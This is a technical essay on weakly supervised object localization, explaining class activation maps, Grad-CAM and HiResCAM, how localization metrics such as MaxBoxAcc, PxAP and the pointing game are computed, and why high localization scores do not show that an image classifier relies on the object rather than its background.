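# Localization scores in weakly supervised object recognition, and whether they track what a classifier uses

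## What is inferred from a localization score

Weakly supervised object localization (WSOL) means using a model trained only on image-level labels to find the labelled object in an image. The model is usually an image classifier, which takes an image and returns a number for each possible label. A score map, computed from the classifier's internal values, is a grid of numbers, one per image location, meant to show how much each location supports a given label. A localization score is any number that measures how well such a map agrees with a box or outline a person has drawn around the object. Engineers wanted these scores to measure how little labelling effort they needed to find objects. Researchers now also read them as evidence of what the classifier relies on, which is a separate claim and harder to establish.

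When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a duck on a pond, we can ask whether it is accurate on this and similar photographs, whether its score map for "duck" falls on the bird, and whether its answer would change if the bird were altered, for instance by covering it with noise, and the pond left alone. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. Most people photograph ducks on water, so a classifier could do well on ordinary photographs by recognizing ponds. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses this example, noting that a duck's feet appear in fewer duck pictures than water does, so a patch of water can be a better clue to the label than a patch of duck.

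Some real classifiers are more sensitive to noise in an object's surroundings than to noise on the object. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) added noise to selected regions of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and measured the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network. For the class "drake", noise on any feature that human annotators had judged not to be part of the bird lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any feature of the bird lowered it by less than 5%. The regions came from a second network's activations rather than hand-drawn outlines, so the boundary between bird and surroundings is approximate, but the difference in accuracy is large. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) also includes cases in which noise on the background hurt highly accurate models much more than noise on the object did. Accuracy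 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the object were different, and many people hope that the score map is a better one.

### Weak supervision

Researchers wanted maps from classifiers to save annotation time. An annotator can label a picture "duck" at a glance, whereas drawing a box takes longer and tracing an outline longer still. Full supervision requires a mask for every training image that marks each pixel as object or not, while weak supervision requires only a single yes or no for the whole image. Choe and colleagues describe learning from these image-level labels as multiple-instance learning. The image is a bag of overlapping patches, and the label "duck" means only that at least one patch shows a duck. The learner has to work out which patch it is by comparing many bags.

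Classifiers trained without boxes can locate objects moderately well, which came as a surprise. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on the 1.3 million labelled training images of the ImageNet challenge, without using any boxes, and then drew boxes from the classifiers' score maps. An image counted as an error if none of five guesses had both the right label and a well-placed box. On the challenge's test images, their best network had an error of 42.9%, or 37.1% with some hand-made rules for choosing boxes. AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%, and the best fully supervised network in the comparison had 26.7%. On a collection of 200 bird species, the boxes were acceptably placed in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance.

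### Class activation maps

The map behind those results is the class activation map, or CAM. It applies to convolutional networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids in which each unit records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place. The network averages every feature map down to one number and feeds these averages to a linear layer, which computes one score per class. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of unit $k$ at grid cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links unit $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant bias term, the score for class $c$ is

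$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

Nothing in this expression depends on the order of summation, so one can add over units first and over places afterwards:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. (Zhou and colleagues write a sum where their text describes an average, but the factor $1/Z$ is the same for every cell, so it does not change the pattern.) They enlarge the grid to the size of the image and overlay it.

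Each number in the map is therefore the exact contribution of the features at one grid cell to the raw score of one class. A cell covers many pixels; in two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted, the grid was 14 by 14. The features at a cell also depend on a wide patch of the image around it, so a cell over the duck may carry information about the water next to it. The softmax then turns the raw scores of all classes into probabilities by comparing them with one another. A region that raises the "duck" and "goose" scores by the same large amount gets a high number in the duck map but does not help distinguish the two.

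Suppose the grid has four cells. The duck fills one, which contributes 4, and water fills the other three, which contribute 2 each. The class score is the average, 2.5. The map peaks on the duck, but 60% of the score comes from the water.

CAM has a practical drawback. Networks without the averaging step need rebuilding and retraining before anyone can compute it, and for VGG-16, a widely used network of the time, this raised the classification error from about 30% to 33%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery. Their method takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each feature map, that is, the rate at which the score would rise if the activation at a given cell rose slightly. It averages these rates over all cells to get one weight per feature map,

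$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

and then forms the weighted sum, with every negative value set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

Setting negative values to zero removes the places that counted against the label. Selvaraju and colleagues do this because, without it, the maps sometimes spread beyond the labelled class and localized worse. So one step in making a map that people read as an explanation was chosen to improve localization.

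In a network that ends in averaging and one linear layer, the gradient at every cell is $w^c_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM reproduces CAM up to a constant factor, except that it sets negative values to zero. In other networks this equivalence does not hold. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, attribute the problem to the averaging of gradients. If the final layer has a separate weight for each place, the true contribution of a place is its own weight times its own activation, but Grad-CAM multiplies every activation in a feature map by the same average weight. Suppose a feature map has one cell on a duck, with activation 1 and weight 4, and one on water, with activation 3 and weight 0. The whole score of 4 comes from the duck. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 2 and assigns 2 to the duck and 6 to the water, so the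 map peaks on the water even though it contributed nothing. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell before adding, and they prove that it recovers the true contributions wherever a network's convolutional part feeds a single linear layer. For networks with several layers after the last feature map, neither method has this guarantee.

### Object, context, spurious cue, reliance

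People discussing these maps tend to switch between terms, so the terms need fixed definitions. The object is the region that the annotated box or mask marks as the thing the label names. The context is the rest of the image.

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the label true. Singla and Feizi contrast it with a core feature, which is always part of the object's definition. They give fingers as an example of a spurious feature for the class "band aid". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the same procedure to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Annotators judged five influential features for each class and found at least one spurious feature in 357 classes.

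Spurious cues and context are different things. A strip of sky above the duck is context, but it predicts nothing if sky is equally common in pictures of everything else. A spurious cue can also lie inside the object's own outline. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps were concentrated on faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several women doctors for nurses. The maps suggested that the network was relying on gender, and the errors supported this. So did retraining: after the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. Because a face is part of a person, anyone who scored the original maps against boxes drawn around the people would have counted them as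 successes.

Reliance, finally, is a fact about what the classifier would do. It is the average drop in the class output when someone alters a region or feature and holds the rest of the image fixed. For a region $r$ and $N$ images,

$$R_c(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_c(x_n) - f_c(\tilde{x}^{\,r}_n)\big],$$

where $f_c$ is the output for the correct class and $\tilde{x}^{\,r}_n$ is image $x_n$ with the region altered. If $f_c$ is a probability, $R_c$ is a loss of confidence; if it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $R_c$ is a loss of accuracy, which is what Singla and Feizi measured for the drake. The number depends on how one alters the region. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that removing a feature also introduces noise, and that it is hard to know which of the two caused the drop. Still, this is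 the quantity people have in mind when they ask whether a classifier "uses" the duck. No box or score map enters into its formula except to pick out the region.

### The inference and its two sides

The inference under test is that if the map falls on the object, the classifier uses the object. This inference dates from the method's introduction, when Zhou and colleagues described the class activation map as showing the regions "used by the CNN to identify that category" and took the boxes drawn from it as evidence of success.

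A localization score measures how well a map matches the object's location, while reliance is a relation between the classifier and the object. Inferring reliance from the score requires what the literature calls faithfulness, meaning that the places the map ranks high must matter to the classifier's output. The score does not measure faithfulness. The word "uses" is also ambiguous, since a classifier might use the object somewhat, mostly, or exclusively. Anyone who cites a high score as reassurance about spurious cues generally needs one of the stronger readings.

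Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) make a serious argument for the inference in *Ablation Path Saliency*. They write that if existing methods score well at the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls on the object, this indicates that the classifier bases its decisions "to a significant degree" on spatially confined features of real objects. The reasoning is that neither the classifier nor the mapping method was given the annotated boxes, so when the peaks repeatedly land on the annotated objects, the obvious explanation is what the classifier learned.

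Some agreement between a map and an object's location is expected whatever the classifier uses, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. In Sagemüller and Verdier's own comparison on 1,000 images from a standard collection, PASCAL VOC, always pointing at the middle of the picture scored 70.9%, against 90.5% for Grad-CAM. The margin was much larger on the difficult images, where the middle scored 41.9% and Grad-CAM 80.4%. *READ* (2026), a study of maps for video classifiers, includes a similar control, a fixed central map that ignores the input, the model and the class, and this map also received substantial localization scores. The argument therefore rests on the margin over such a control, which is large on the difficult images. It also requires the map to depend on the classifier. Draelos and Carin cite earlier tests in which some popular methods, though not Grad-CAM, gave convincing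 maps for networks with randomized weights.

Sagemüller and Verdier advise against making the pointing game score the main criterion for a good mapping method. They note that the classifier limits how well a method can score, and suggest that misses may be the most informative cases, since a peak outside the box can reveal that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the image, such as the background. Their own method scored below Grad-CAM (84.3% on the same VOC images), and they suggest that its extra misses may reflect greater sensitivity to odd behaviour in the classifier. This explanation favours their method, and the scores cannot refute it, because a miss can come from either a bad map of a good classifier or a good map of a bad one.

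On the other side, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, hold that localization and faithfulness are separate properties and that neither can substitute for the other. They define localization as spatial alignment with a meaningful reference region, and faithfulness as whether the regions ranked as important affect the output under a specified intervention. They study brain scans, where the object is a tumour. A classifier may use evidence both inside and outside the tumour, so a map concentrated on the tumour does not show that those pixels matter most. Earlier work had shown that one can predict the type of tumour in the collection they use from information outside the tumour. In their own experiment, a training method raised localization scores without a consistent gain in faithfulness.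 The experiment covers only one dataset, one network design and one random seed, as they acknowledge, but their conceptual argument does not depend on it.

*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) also treats localization and faithfulness as distinct dimensions, and Selvaraju and colleagues tested them in different experiments in 2016. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of an image one at a time, measured how much the class score changed, and compared the result with the map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean the same ordering of patches. They correctly concluded that Grad-CAM did better than the earlier methods in the comparison, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak support for an inference that depends on the map being faithful.

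The two positions can both be right. Sagemüller and Verdier treat a high score as an indication, across a benchmark, that objects matter to some significant degree. Akter and colleagues deny that the score measures how much objects matter, or that a higher score implies they matter more. To tell whether the indication is useful or misleading, we would need to know how many of the classifiers whose maps land on the object would still give the same answer if the object were altered. Neither group altered the annotated objects to measure this.

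## How a localization score is computed

A localization score starts from a score map and an annotation and ends as a single number. Researchers make several choices along the way, and the same map can do well or badly depending on them. A made-up example shows how. Picture a photograph of a duck divided into a 4 by 4 grid, with the duck filling the four cells at the top left and water everywhere else. Suppose the class activation map for "duck" is

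$$M=\begin{pmatrix}6&4&1&1\\2.5&1.5&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&3.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The duck cells hold 6, 4, 2.5 and 1.5. One water cell in the far corner holds 3.5, and the remaining cells each hold 1.

### From map to box

Raw values differ so much between images that no single cut-off would suit them all, so researchers first rescale each map. Some divide by the highest value. Others use min-max normalization, which also moves the lowest value to zero:

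$$\bar{s}_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}}{\max M},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}-\min M}{\max M-\min M}.$$

Choe and colleagues use min-max normalization, which turns the duck map into

$$s=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.6&0&0\\0.3&0.1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A threshold $\tau$ then splits the grid. Cells at or above $\tau$ count as object and the rest as background. Write $P_\tau$ for the cells that pass and $T$ for the cells an annotator has marked as duck. The mask IoU is their overlap divided by their combined area:

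$$\mathrm{IoU}(\tau)=\frac{|P_\tau\cap T|}{|P_\tau\cup T|}.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, two duck cells and the water cell pass. Two cells lie in both sets and five lie in at least one, so the IoU is 0.4. It rises to 0.6 at a threshold of 0.2 and to 0.8 at 0.1, though neither the map nor the classifier has changed.

The kind of normalization also affects the score. Choe and colleagues list the rules that earlier papers used. One of these papers introduced CutMix, a training method that pastes patches of one picture into another. The paper describes a threshold of 0.15 after division by the maximum, but its code applies 0.15 after min-max normalization. On the duck map, the rule in the paper passes all sixteen cells, which gives an IoU of 0.25, and the rule in the code passes four, which gives an IoU of 0.6.

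Many image collections have boxes but no outlines. For these, the usual procedure takes the largest connected region among the cells that pass, draws the tightest box around it, and computes the IoU of that box with the annotated one. On the duck map, the results at four thresholds are:

| Threshold | Duck cells kept | Water cells kept | Mask IoU | Box IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
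| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The box is perfect at a threshold of 0.2 even though the map misses a quarter of the duck and includes a patch of water. The three duck cells in the map span the duck's full width and height, and the water cell doesn't affect the box because it does not touch the largest region. If the water cell were right beside the duck in the top row, the box would grow to six cells and its IoU would fall to 0.67, while mask IoU would stay the same. Background evidence can therefore lower a box score or leave it unchanged, depending only on where it lies.

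### BoxAcc, MaxBoxAcc and MaxBoxAccV2

BoxAcc is the share of images whose box is good enough. For $N$ images, with $B^{(n)}$ the annotated box of image $n$ and $\delta$ the overlap required,

$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),B^{(n)}\big)\ge\delta\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an image has several annotated boxes, a match with any of them will do. MaxBoxAcc takes the threshold that works best:

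$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta)=\max_\tau\,\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta),\qquad\text{usually with }\delta=0.5.$$

The duck map succeeds at every threshold above 0 and up to 0.6. But all the images in a dataset must share one threshold. If a second image's map succeeds only above 0.7, no threshold works for both, and MaxBoxAcc for the pair is 50%.

Choe and colleagues introduced the maximum because fixed thresholds had made methods look better than they were. Several successors to CAM hide parts of the image or its features during training, so the network learns to recognize more of the object. Their maps are often flatter, and a flatter map gives a larger box at a fixed threshold such as 0.2. Their advantage over CAM almost disappeared when each method used its best threshold and the same number of images with bounding boxes for tuning. The best of five newer methods beat CAM by 0.2 points on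 average across three datasets.

Finding the threshold that gives the maximum score requires the test boxes. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) object that a user who has only image labels could never do this, so the published scores are too high. They tried setting the threshold on separate validation images instead. With true boxes on those images, CAM's score on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, fell only from 70.40 to 69.50. With rough boxes from Selective Search, an older algorithm that groups similar pixels and needs no training, the score fell from 69.89 to 27.97. The objection is strong for anyone who wants to use the predicted boxes. The best threshold is fairer for comparing the maps themselves, because a badly chosen one can lower the score by more than forty points for reasons unrelated to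 what the classifier learned.

In a longer journal version of their work, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, replaced MaxBoxAcc with a second version:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAccV2}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\delta\in\{0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}}\max_\tau\,\mathrm{BoxAccV2}(\tau,\delta).$$

BoxAccV2 draws a box around every connected region, not just the largest, and keeps the box that best matches an annotation. It averages the score over three values of $\delta$ (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), so rough boxes get some credit and tight ones get more. With the map's threshold fixed at 0.5, the duck map would pass at the two lower values of $\delta$ and fail at 0.7, for an average of 0.67. If the threshold can vary, the map passes at all three values.

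Keeping the best box makes sense if the aim is to find small objects, but it also makes the score more lenient towards background evidence. Suppose the water patch covered three adjoining cells at 0.5 each. At a threshold of 0.5 it would be the largest region, so the old procedure would box the water and score a miss. The new procedure would use the box on the duck instead.

### Scores without a threshold

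The pointing game looks only at the highest point of each map:

$$\mathrm{PG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_{ij}s^{(n)}_{ij}\in T^{(n)}\big].$$

The duck map peaks on the duck, so it counts as a hit, and it would even if the water cell scored 0.99. When only boxes are available, $T$ is the inside of the box, so a peak on the water between a duck's neck and its tail also counts as a hit. Murtaza and colleagues found that the peaks of ordinary CAM maps fell inside the box in 98.00% of CUB test images and 89.03% of ImageNet images. These rates are much higher than CAM's box scores because placing one point inside a box is easier than predicting the box itself.

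Energy share uses the whole map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, proposed it as an extension of the pointing game:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in T}s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}}.$$

After min-max normalization, the duck cells add up to 2.0 and the whole map to 2.5, so the energy share is 0.8. On the raw map, the duck cells add up to 14 out of 28.5, so the share is only 0.49. Subtracting the minimum causes this difference, because dividing by the maximum alone would leave the share unchanged. The subtraction removes 16 of the 28.5 units that make up the score for "duck", or 56%. This is harmless if each cell also adds the same uniform amount to the score for "goose". If "goose" gets none of it, the subtraction removes more than half of the evidence for the label, most of it from the water.

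Pixel average precision, PxAP, keeps the idea of a threshold but uses all of them. At each threshold, precision is the fraction of passing pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the fraction of object pixels that pass:

$$\mathrm{PxPrec}(\tau)=\frac{|P_\tau\cap T|}{|P_\tau|},\qquad \mathrm{PxRec}(\tau)=\frac{|P_\tau\cap T|}{|T|}.$$

Going from the highest threshold to the lowest, one weights each precision by the recall gained at that step:

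$$\mathrm{PxAP}=\sum_l\mathrm{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\,\big[\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_l)-\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\big].$$

For the duck map, each duck cell adds 0.25 to recall. Precision is 1 after each of the first two duck cells, 3/4 after the third and 4/5 after the fourth, so PxAP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8), or about 0.89. The water cell lowers precision only for the duck cells ranked below it. On a real dataset, PxAP pools the pixels of all images, which gives large objects more weight. The journal version's mPxAP averages separate scores for each class, so every class counts equally.

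The same map scores a full hit in the pointing game, 0.49 or 0.8 on energy share, 0.89 on PxAP, and from 0.25 to 0.8 on mask IoU. A localization figure is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with its metric, normalization and threshold rule.

### Top-1 localization

Many papers report another number, top-1 localization accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier's first answer $\hat{y}$ is the true label $y$ and the box is good:

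$$\mathrm{Top1Loc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}^{(n)}=y^{(n)}\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}^{(n)}\ge 0.5\big].$$

A classifier scores 50% if it classifies half of the images correctly and always produces a good box, or if it classifies every image correctly and produces a good box half of the time. The score can therefore rise when classification improves, even if the maps stay the same.

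Choe and colleagues compared CAM with ADL, a method that blanks out the most active features during training, and found that which one scored higher on CUB depended on the metric. On all three networks they tried, ADL had higher MaxBoxAcc but lower top-1 localization than CAM. On VGG, for instance, ADL scored 75.6 on MaxBoxAcc and CAM scored 71.1, but on top-1 localization ADL scored 39.2 and CAM scored 45.8. They attribute ADL's weak top-1 result on VGG, which was well below the published one, to a shorter training schedule that left the classifier less accurate.

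MaxBoxAcc and PxAP avoid the mixture by always using the map for the true label, even when the classifier predicted a different one. This is right for measuring localization, but it creates a small problem for studying what the classifier relies on, because some of the maps in the average show evidence for a label it did not predict.

### What no learning at all scores

A fixed central map can score well on box and mask metrics, as the centre of the image did in the pointing game. Choe and colleagues measured this with a round blob at the centre of every image. The blob's width doesn't affect MaxBoxAcc, because choosing the best threshold amounts to choosing the best size for one central box. The table gives their results from both versions of the work, with CAM averaged over three networks. OpenImages is a collection of photographs with object outlines.

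| Dataset | Metric | Centre blob | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MaxBoxAcc | 52.5 | 63.5 |
| CUB | MaxBoxAcc | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| OpenImages | PxAP | 45.8 | 59.1 |
| ImageNet | MaxBoxAccV2 | 48.9 | 62.4 |
| CUB | mPxAP | 55.9 | 70.8 |
| OpenImages | mPxAP | 46.7 | 60.5 |

CAM scores 68.8 on CUB, while the blob, which ignores the picture, scores 59.7. In the first three rows of the table, CAM closes a little under a quarter of the gap between the blob's score and a perfect score. On CUB, 66% of the classifiers that Choe and colleagues trained with randomly chosen settings did worse than the blob. The task itself is not that hard, since a network trained directly on about five photographs per species with the birds boxed scored 92.0.

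The score also depends on the method used to make the map, even when the classifier is the same. In the journal version, Choe and colleagues took the classifiers whose CAM maps scored 60.5 on OpenImages and made new maps from their input gradients, which measure how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. One variant, which combines guided backpropagation with averaging over noisy copies of the image, scored 44.9 on average. That is below the score of the centre blob, which the same classifiers' CAM maps beat by almost fourteen points.

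For energy share, the relevant floor is the size of the object. Consider a map with the same value $v$ in each of its $Z$ cells. Its energy share is

$$E_{\text{uniform}}=\frac{v\,|T|}{v\,Z}=\frac{|T|}{Z},$$

which is just the fraction of the image that the object covers. In the duck example this is 0.25, so a share of 0.8 is 3.2 times what a uniform map would get. An object that fills 60% of the frame scores 0.6 for free. If the map gives it 0.7, its cells are on average only slightly more than their fair share. An object that fills 5% of the frame and gets 0.4 has eight times its fair share, yet the average over a dataset treats it as the worse result.

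Because objects fill most of the frame in many ImageNet images, Wang and colleagues excluded every image in which the object covered more than half, and tested 500 of the rest. Grad-CAM had an energy share of 48.1%, and their own method, Score-CAM, had 63.7%. The filter puts the floor, which is the score a uniform map would get, below 50%. But their comparison didn't include a uniform map, so it isn't clear how far above the floor 48.1% is. It would be a strong result if the boxes covered 20% of the frame on average, and a weak one if they covered 40%. The difference between the two methods can be interpreted without knowing the floor, because both were tested on the same images.

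Object size affects the pointing game in the same way. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, used a map of random points as their baseline. The probability that a random point hits an object is about equal to the fraction of the frame the object covers. When objects are near the middle of the frame, the centre point is a harder baseline to beat and the better one to use.

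### MaxBoxAcc against plain IoU

MaxBoxAcc gives a box with an IoU of 50.1% the same credit as a nearly perfect one, but gives a box at 49.9% no credit. Murtaza and colleagues therefore also averaged the IoU over all images. For all eight methods they tested, the gap between the two scores was larger on CUB, the bird dataset, than on ImageNet. SAT, a transformer-based method from 2023, scored 92.14 on MaxBoxAcc on CUB, while its average IoU was 73.12 (73.67 in the same paper's tables). They conclude that MaxBoxAcc makes CUB look nearly solved when it is not.

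MaxBoxAcc and IoU measure different things, so the gap alone does not show that either is wrong. If every box had an IoU of exactly 0.73, MaxBoxAcc would be 100, even though the boxes could still be much improved. The choice of metric can also affect rankings. On ImageNet, the hide-and-seek method scored slightly below CAM on MaxBoxAcc (63.77 against 64.06) and slightly above it on IoU (58.49 against 57.89). Differences this small should not determine which method is considered better, but papers in this field have often claimed progress on margins of a point or two. Murtaza and colleagues put the total gain on ImageNet from CAM in 2016 to SAT in 2023 at about 6 points of MaxBoxAcc and 4.9 of IoU.

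### No term for a changed image

All of these formulas take a finished map and an annotation, and some also take a threshold or a required overlap. Top-1 localization also uses the predicted label. None of them contains $f_c(\tilde{x})$, the classifier's output on an altered image, which the formula for reliance requires.

Score-CAM alters the image while making its map. It keeps only the part of the picture that one feature map highlights, runs the classifier on what is left, and uses the resulting class score as that feature map's weight. The energy share of the finished map is still the sum of its values inside a box divided by their sum over the grid, so an identical map made another way would have the same energy share.

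Two classifiers can produce the same map, and so have the same pointing game result, energy share, IoU, MaxBoxAcc and PxAP, but respond differently when the object is removed. Suppose both produce the raw duck map $M$, so that each gives "duck" a score of 28.5/16, or 1.78. Suppose also that painting out the duck reduces its four cells to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The score for "duck" then drops to 14.5/16, or 0.91. In one classifier, "goose" scores 0.5 with or without the duck, so the answer is still "duck". In the other, "goose" scores 1.2 in both cases, so the answer changes.

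## Why a low score need not mean reliance on context

A score map sometimes misses the labelled object because the classifier relies on the surroundings, but a low score can have other causes. The map can spread onto the background because image labels carry too little information about where the object ends. And if a classifier recognizes ducks by their heads alone, its map will overlap poorly with the whole bird, even though the classifier uses no context.

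### When the background predicts the label

Choe and colleagues state the problem of missing information as a lemma. Cut a collection of photographs into patches and sort the patches by what they show, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. Call each of these types a cue, $M$. Let $Y=1$ if the photograph carries the label "duck", and let $T(M)=1$ if the cue is part of the object and 0 if it is background. Score each cue by the probability that a photograph has the label, given one patch of that type:

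$$s(M)=p(Y=1\mid M).$$

The lemma assumes that the learner knows this probability exactly, but a real classifier can only estimate it. Choe and colleagues treat each CAM cell as an estimate of $p(Y=1\mid M)$ for the patch beneath it, because training adjusts the average of the cell values to match the image label.

The lemma says that a threshold $\tau$ exists for which $s(M)\ge\tau$ picks out exactly the object cues if and only if

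$$\frac{p(Y=1\mid M^{\mathrm{fg}})}{p(Y=1\mid M^{\mathrm{bg}})}\ge 1$$

for every object cue $M^{\mathrm{fg}}$ and every background cue $M^{\mathrm{bg}}$, leaving aside cases of probability zero. In other words, every part of the object must predict the label at least as well as every part of the background. If this holds, one can place the threshold between the weakest object cue and the strongest background cue. If some background cue beats some object cue, any threshold low enough to let the object cue through also lets the background cue through. (The lemma assumes continuously varying scores, which makes exact ties negligible. With a short list of cues, the object cues must score strictly higher.)

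Suppose the probability of "duck" is 0.95 given a head, 0.7 given water and 0.4 given feet. The probability is lowest for feet because gulls and geese have similar ones. Suppose also that heads cover 20% of the picture, feet 5% and water 75%.

| Threshold | Cues counted as duck | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7, up to 0.95 | Head | 0.80 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.7 | Head, water | 0.20 |
| 0.4 or below | Head, water, feet | 0.25 |

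No threshold separates the duck from the water, because any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. But the lemma rules out only a perfect mask, and the best threshold still gives an IoU of 0.8 because the feet are small. For the score to be low, the background has to outrank a large part of the object. If the head covered 5% of the picture and the feet 20%, for example, the best IoU would be 0.25.

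The fact that duck photographs contain more water than feet does not by itself make water the better clue. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})}=\frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}.$$

If water is 20 times as common as feet in duck photographs, but 40 times as common as feet in the whole collection, feet are the better clue, because a photograph with feet is twice as likely to show a duck as a photograph with water.

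The formula also suggests fixing the data by collecting more duck photographs that show feet or more photographs of water without ducks, both of which Choe and colleagues propose as future work. Suppose 700 of 1,000 water patches come from duck photographs. Adding 1,100 water patches from photographs without ducks lowers the probability of "duck" given water from 0.7 to 0.33. Feet then score higher than water, and a threshold of 0.35 separates the duck perfectly.

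Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, trained a network on data with this kind of balance to find small drones in thermal video. Its only labels for this task were whether each frame contained a drone. Three quarters of each training batch consisted of pairs of frames from the same video, one with the drone and one without, so much of the scenery appeared under both labels. On validation videos, the peak of the map fell within 16 pixels of the drone's centre in 54.5% of the frames that contained one. When the researchers shuffled the labels used to train the network's features, but kept the correct labels for its final layer, the figure was 0.9%. Correct yes-or-no labels can therefore teach a network a good deal about location. The shuffling tested only the labels, so it doesn't show how much the matched backgrounds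 helped.

### What the lemma proves

The probabilities in the lemma describe a collection of photographs, not a trained network. $p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})=0.7$ means that a patch of water, seen on its own, is fairly good evidence of a duck. A classifier's reliance on water is how much its output changes when someone alters the water and leaves the duck in view.

A classifier can entirely ignore context that predicts the label. Suppose every duck photograph shows a duck's head and no other photograph does. A classifier that uses only heads is always right, and painting out the water changes none of its answers, even though the probability of "duck" given water can be 0.7. A second classifier, trained on the same photographs, might combine evidence from heads and water. The lemma applies to both in the same way, so we cannot use it to determine which of them relies on water.

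Choe and colleagues conclude more broadly that when the condition fails, "no WSOL method can make a correct prediction", but the lemma covers only methods that put a threshold on $p(Y=1\mid M)$. Larger patches might be better evidence because they could show the feet together with the duck's body, and a method could also score the cues by some other rule. But image labels alone may not reveal which rule is right. If every photograph of a train also shows tracks, and no other photograph shows either, "train" and "train plus tracks" fit the labels equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge from another source.

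### Trains on tracks, snowmobiles on snow

A person can supply that knowledge in a few seconds per class. In *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) consider classes whose objects regularly appear with the same background, such as trains on tracks and snowmobiles on snow. They collect all the regions that CAM marks as the object in the training images and group them by the network's internal features, usually into two clusters per class. An annotator views heat maps of each cluster on about a dozen images and labels the cluster as either the object or a distractor, something that only accompanies the object. In a new image, their program deletes from the map every location that best matches a distractor cluster.

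Annotating the 1,000 ImageNet classes took less than six hours and revealed distractors in 182 of them. Localization in those classes improved by 4.9 points on average. It rose from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles and from 42% to 80% for speedboats.

Kolesnikov and Lampert got these results without retraining the network, so the classifier's predictions and any reliance on snow stayed the same. The score for snowmobiles still nearly doubled, so the original 32% cannot measure reliance on snow. The improvement also shows that the network's features already separated snowmobiles from snow, even though the labels didn't indicate which of the two was the object.

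Kolesnikov and Lampert did not alter the snow to test whether the network would recognize a snowmobile on grass. High CAM values on snow cannot show whether it would, because the snow may have raised the scores of other snowy classes by as much.

For a few classes, deleting the distractors made localization worse. A box around a whole person often overlaps a bath towel's box well enough to count as correct. Sandals can consist of disconnected pieces, and including the foot in the map can join them into one region. Background in a map can therefore raise a box score as well as lower it.

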